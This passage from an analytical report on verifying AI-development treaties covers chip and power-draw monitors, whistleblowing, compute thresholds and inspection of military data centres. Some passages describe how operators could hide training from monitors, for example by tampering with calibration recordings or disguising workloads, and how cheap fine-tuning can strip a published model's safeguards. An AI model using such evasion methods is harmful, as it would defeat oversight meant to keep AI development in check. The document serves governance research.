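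Nobody had tried to disguise the sites in that test. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. Electricity records would help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and inspectors would need the power company's cooperation.

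*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, but only if it had already obtained the chips.

### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector inside a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers and look for broken seals. But a rack that is training a banned model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions. Shavit proposed that the chips themselves keep evidence:

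1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The developer stores the copy with a full record of the training run, including the data and settings.
3. An inspector later picks the chip at random, reads the hash and checks that nobody has tampered with the hardware.
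4. The developer shows that the declared run really produces data with that hash. To do so, it repeats parts of the training under conditions that both sides trust.
5. The inspector checks the record against the rules, for example a limit on total compute.

If no declared run matches the hash, the developer has hidden something. However, the same chips do other work, such as climate modelling, which Shavit found no straightforward way to tell apart from training. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that adding new features to chips would take several years. A rival might not trust the new features, since nobody can examine a whole finished advanced chip without destroying it.

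Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work. One kind measures electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor onto the power supply of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

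Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded GPU supply current during permitted work and flagged anything different, rather than teaching software what training looks like. On the test day he hid 188 usable episodes of training inside ordinary inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

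The monitor's weakness is the recordings used to calibrate it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

False alarms could also be a problem on a large scale. One alarm every 8.8 hours is easy to investigate on a single chip, but at the same rate 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 alarms an hour. Inspectors would need stricter criteria for an alarm, and might then miss some cheating. Kimpson used one chip and a model about a thousandth of the size of many commercial ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform in a real data centre.

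Measuring the total amount of computing is harder than recognising its type. A chip can use different amounts of energy for the same number of operations, depending on the voltage and the number format, and the operator controls both. An operator could therefore cheat by running the declared work efficiently and using the saved energy for hidden work.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether power readings could reveal hidden work on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the tightest extra restrictions, including the right to rerun the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9% would equal the capacity of 5,900 chips,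 enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

A second kind of device monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that computes hashes of all the traffic. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

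The device would make it hard to send out a model trained in secret, but would not stop the training itself. The building would also need guards, because someone could carry the model out on a drive. So far Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Pilots of other methods have started. The engineering firm Amodo is building one that repeats declared work on a rack of H200s and compares the results, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, tests devices on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes both positive and negative findings. Both companies want the technology adopted, so the independent team's results will be better evidence than the companies' own accounts.

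This work is still far from a working system for tens of thousands of chips. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected states to find ways around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments contributed to that progress but also revealed new ways to cheat.

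The United States and China would also have to trust the same verification equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop this equipment in ways both trust. The paper shows that experts from both sides can work on the problem together, though neither government has endorsed it.

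### People who know

Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and it can reveal a hidden site that every sensor would miss. Suppose each person who knew enough to report a secret project had a 1% chance of doing so each year. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 87%. With 20, it would be about 18%, so small teams are harder to catch, as are small training runs.

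This calculation is too optimistic for a country where informants risk prison and their families may suffer. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first senior defector reached the West only in 1989. An agreement could require states to protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff in private. Baker and colleagues count interviews as a separate layer, but their value depends on whether accomplices can lie convincingly.

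Intelligence agencies can also find what inspectors are not allowed to see. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, before the plant started operating. But American and British intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so other states may reasonably want evidence they can check themselves before they punish anyone.

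### Why a fixed threshold stops working

A limit on training compute becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would become much easier to hide:

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
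| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |

After about a year, the training run would fit in a data centre that satellites might miss. After four years, it would fit in a few containers. Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to inspect many more universities and companies. Restrictions on research, which MIRI also proposes, might slow the decline in the computing power needed.

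Newer chips shrink the site further. A chip three times as fast as an H100 would cut the 1,100 chips in the third year to fewer than 400. A rule can account for this by counting H100-equivalents, but satellite monitoring cannot, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment rather than computing power.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Six hidden clusters of 5,000 H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if they could share their results fast enough. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips must constantly exchange updates, but researchers are finding methods that need less communication. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will become almost as efficient as training in one place. Inspectors would then have to monitor small data centres too.

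Downloadable models are the most basic limit on this kind of control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without leaving a trace, and no inspection can bring them back. Many models can run on ordinary consumer hardware. People can also retrain them cheaply. By the usual rule of thumb, retraining a model with 200 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

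About two days of further training on sixteen H100s might be enough to remove an existing model's safeguards, yet it would fall far below the 10²³ FLOP limit that MIRI's draft sets for such training. An agreement would therefore have to control dangerous models before anyone published them. For models already in circulation, governments would have to rely on defences, such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

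Thresholds still work well for limiting how far the leading developers can advance. These developers also benefit from better methods, but so far they have used the gains to train even stronger models, so the largest runs should stay fairly easy to find. Thresholds work badly for stopping everyone else from reaching a fixed level of capability.

### The problem with exempting the military

Most AI laws exempt armed forces, and governments would probably want the same exemption in a treaty. But a state could then continue a banned project by transferring it to the defence ministry. It could keep the same engineers, chips and building, and inspectors would lose access.

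If the agreement covers military data centres, inspections will risk exposing military secrets. An enemy who knows a data centre's location can target it. The centre's models and data may reveal what an army can detect and whom it is watching. Even the amount of computing can be sensitive, because a sudden rise in the use of targeting software might reveal that an attack is coming.

Earlier arms control agreements faced versions of this problem.

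The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid its members from powering submarines with nuclear reactors. A clause in the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons. The state must tell the IAEA how much material it has withdrawn, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. No state had used the clause before Australia and Brazil began discussing arrangements with the agency in the 2020s.

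An AI agreement could similarly let armed forces withdraw a declared number of chips from monitoring. But fuel in a sealed submarine reactor is hard to remove and turn into a bomb, whereas a chip needs no changes to train a banned model. The exemption would be safe only if the exempt chips were too few for a banned training run. A thousand H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so exempting that many would be compatible with a limit at that level for now. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they could reach it in about a month. Armed forces may also want far more than a thousand chips.

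The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers military sites as well as civilian ones. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. But the host can use "managed access" to protect its secrets, for example by covering equipment, removing papers, switching off computer screens, and letting inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

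Inspectors could visit a military data centre on similar terms. They could count chips whose labels are covered and check the seals on monitoring devices without seeing any screens. But the convention can give the host about five days between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' entry. Traces of chemicals may survive that long, but an operator can delete a model in minutes. Inspectors would therefore depend on devices that had already recorded what the chips were doing.

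Challenge inspections also need a government willing to request one, and no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Inspecting what a state declares doesn't prove that it has nothing else. In 2017 the convention's inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain held Russia responsible.

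The ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors, and their absence helped the Soviet programme. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites. They visited several civilian sites but never agreed on rules for visiting military ones, and the effort collapsed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would miss cheating and expose biodefence work and trade secrets.

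Biology is hard to inspect because a small laboratory can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment. Retraining a downloaded model is hard to inspect for similar reasons, as it needs little hardware and looks like legitimate work. Large training runs are a better subject for an agreement, since they need tens of thousands of specialised chips. The Soviet case suggests that if states signed a ban without inspection because inspection seemed too difficult, at least one of them might use the ban as cover for breaking it.

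New START, a 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is the most encouraging precedent. It let each country inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Each missile had its own identification number. Inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads worked. The two countries completed 328 inspections at some of their most secret sites.

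States will therefore accept foreign inspectors at military sites if the inspectors learn only what they need to. Checks on the AI limits could follow the same principle, with numbered chips, covered equipment and short-notice visits. But inspectors cannot see how much a chip has computed the way they can count warheads, so they would also need trustworthy records.

New START also shows how much inspection depends on politics. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Satellites still gave each side a rough idea of the other's missiles. But if AI inspections stopped, a state could start a banned training run the next day, and its rival might learn little from outside.

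### Options for military data centres

Governments could leave military computing out of an agreement, inspect it fully, or use checks that reveal only the size and type of a computation.

| Option | What inspectors learn about the military | Where a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-only rules | Almost nothing | In any military data centre |
| Limits on all large runs, with full inspection | Possibly models, data and operations | At hidden sites |
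| Limits on all large runs, with checks of size and type only | How many chips there are and roughly what they do | At hidden sites, or by disguising the work |

Civilian-only rules would be the easiest to agree on and would do some good at first, because companies lead frontier development. A sudden transfer of thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers to a defence ministry would also be hard to hide. But a rival could not tell whether the ministry was training a banned model or just running permitted ones. Each government would probably assume its rival was training a banned model and prepare its own military project.

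Full inspection would close this gap, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other read its military models. Limiting inspections to size and type is the most promising compromise. Harack (2026) similarly argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets.

An army might register all its advanced chips and allow sealed devices beside them. The devices would report whether the chips had trained anything above the limit, perhaps only once a month so that nobody could use the reports to predict an attack. If a device raised an alarm, inspectors could make a short visit under managed access. Harack and colleagues suggest that researchers explore containerised data centres, which inspectors could verify before the army moved them to secret locations. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other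 secret equipment so that later visits would be less intrusive.

These checks would work much better for some rules than for others. Checking a limit on total compute only requires measuring how much training took place. Amodei prefers a limit on what a model can do, but checking that requires testing the model. The United States and China could do so in a neutral data centre that they built and guarded together, where neither could see the other's data. It would be far harder to persuade a defence ministry to send its best model there than to accept a sealed meter.

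Training and inference are also becoming harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can go into generating the model's attempts at a task, which is inference. A military might claim that a data centre was answering officers' questions while using it to produce material to train a stronger model elsewhere. Inspectors would have to limit the total number of chips as well as the type of work, or check a sample of the inputs and outputs against the declared use.

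### Limits on battlefield use

A limit on training would do little to control how armies use AI in combat. Maven already uses existing models to help choose targets, and an army could keep using them even if all new frontier training stopped. Many autonomous weapons need only small models. A single H100 can perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, enough to train a simple image-recognition model, so a compute threshold low enough to cover this work would also cover almost everyone else.

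Battlefield rules are also much harder to verify. Inspectors can count drones, but a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may be physically identical to one that does not. The difference may be a single software setting, which the army could change after the inspectors left. Even if inspectors read the code, they would have to be sure the drone ran the same code in battle. Armies have good reasons to keep that code secret, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognised a tank could learn to fool it.

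Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and only limited after five years of serious effort. The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions is one such rule. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

States can still learn something after weapons have been used. Investigators can examine a drone's wreckage, look for a radio link to an operator and interview captured soldiers. If a drone repeatedly hit targets after jamming had cut its link, it probably chose or followed them on its own. This is weak evidence that it chose them, since a person may have picked the targets before the link failed.

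The Senate's draft defence bill would require targeting records, and records of this kind would be much better evidence. A foreign government is unlikely to see them, but a domestic court or legislature might. National oversight will therefore probably have to do most of the checking of battlefield use, whereas inspectors could check large training runs.
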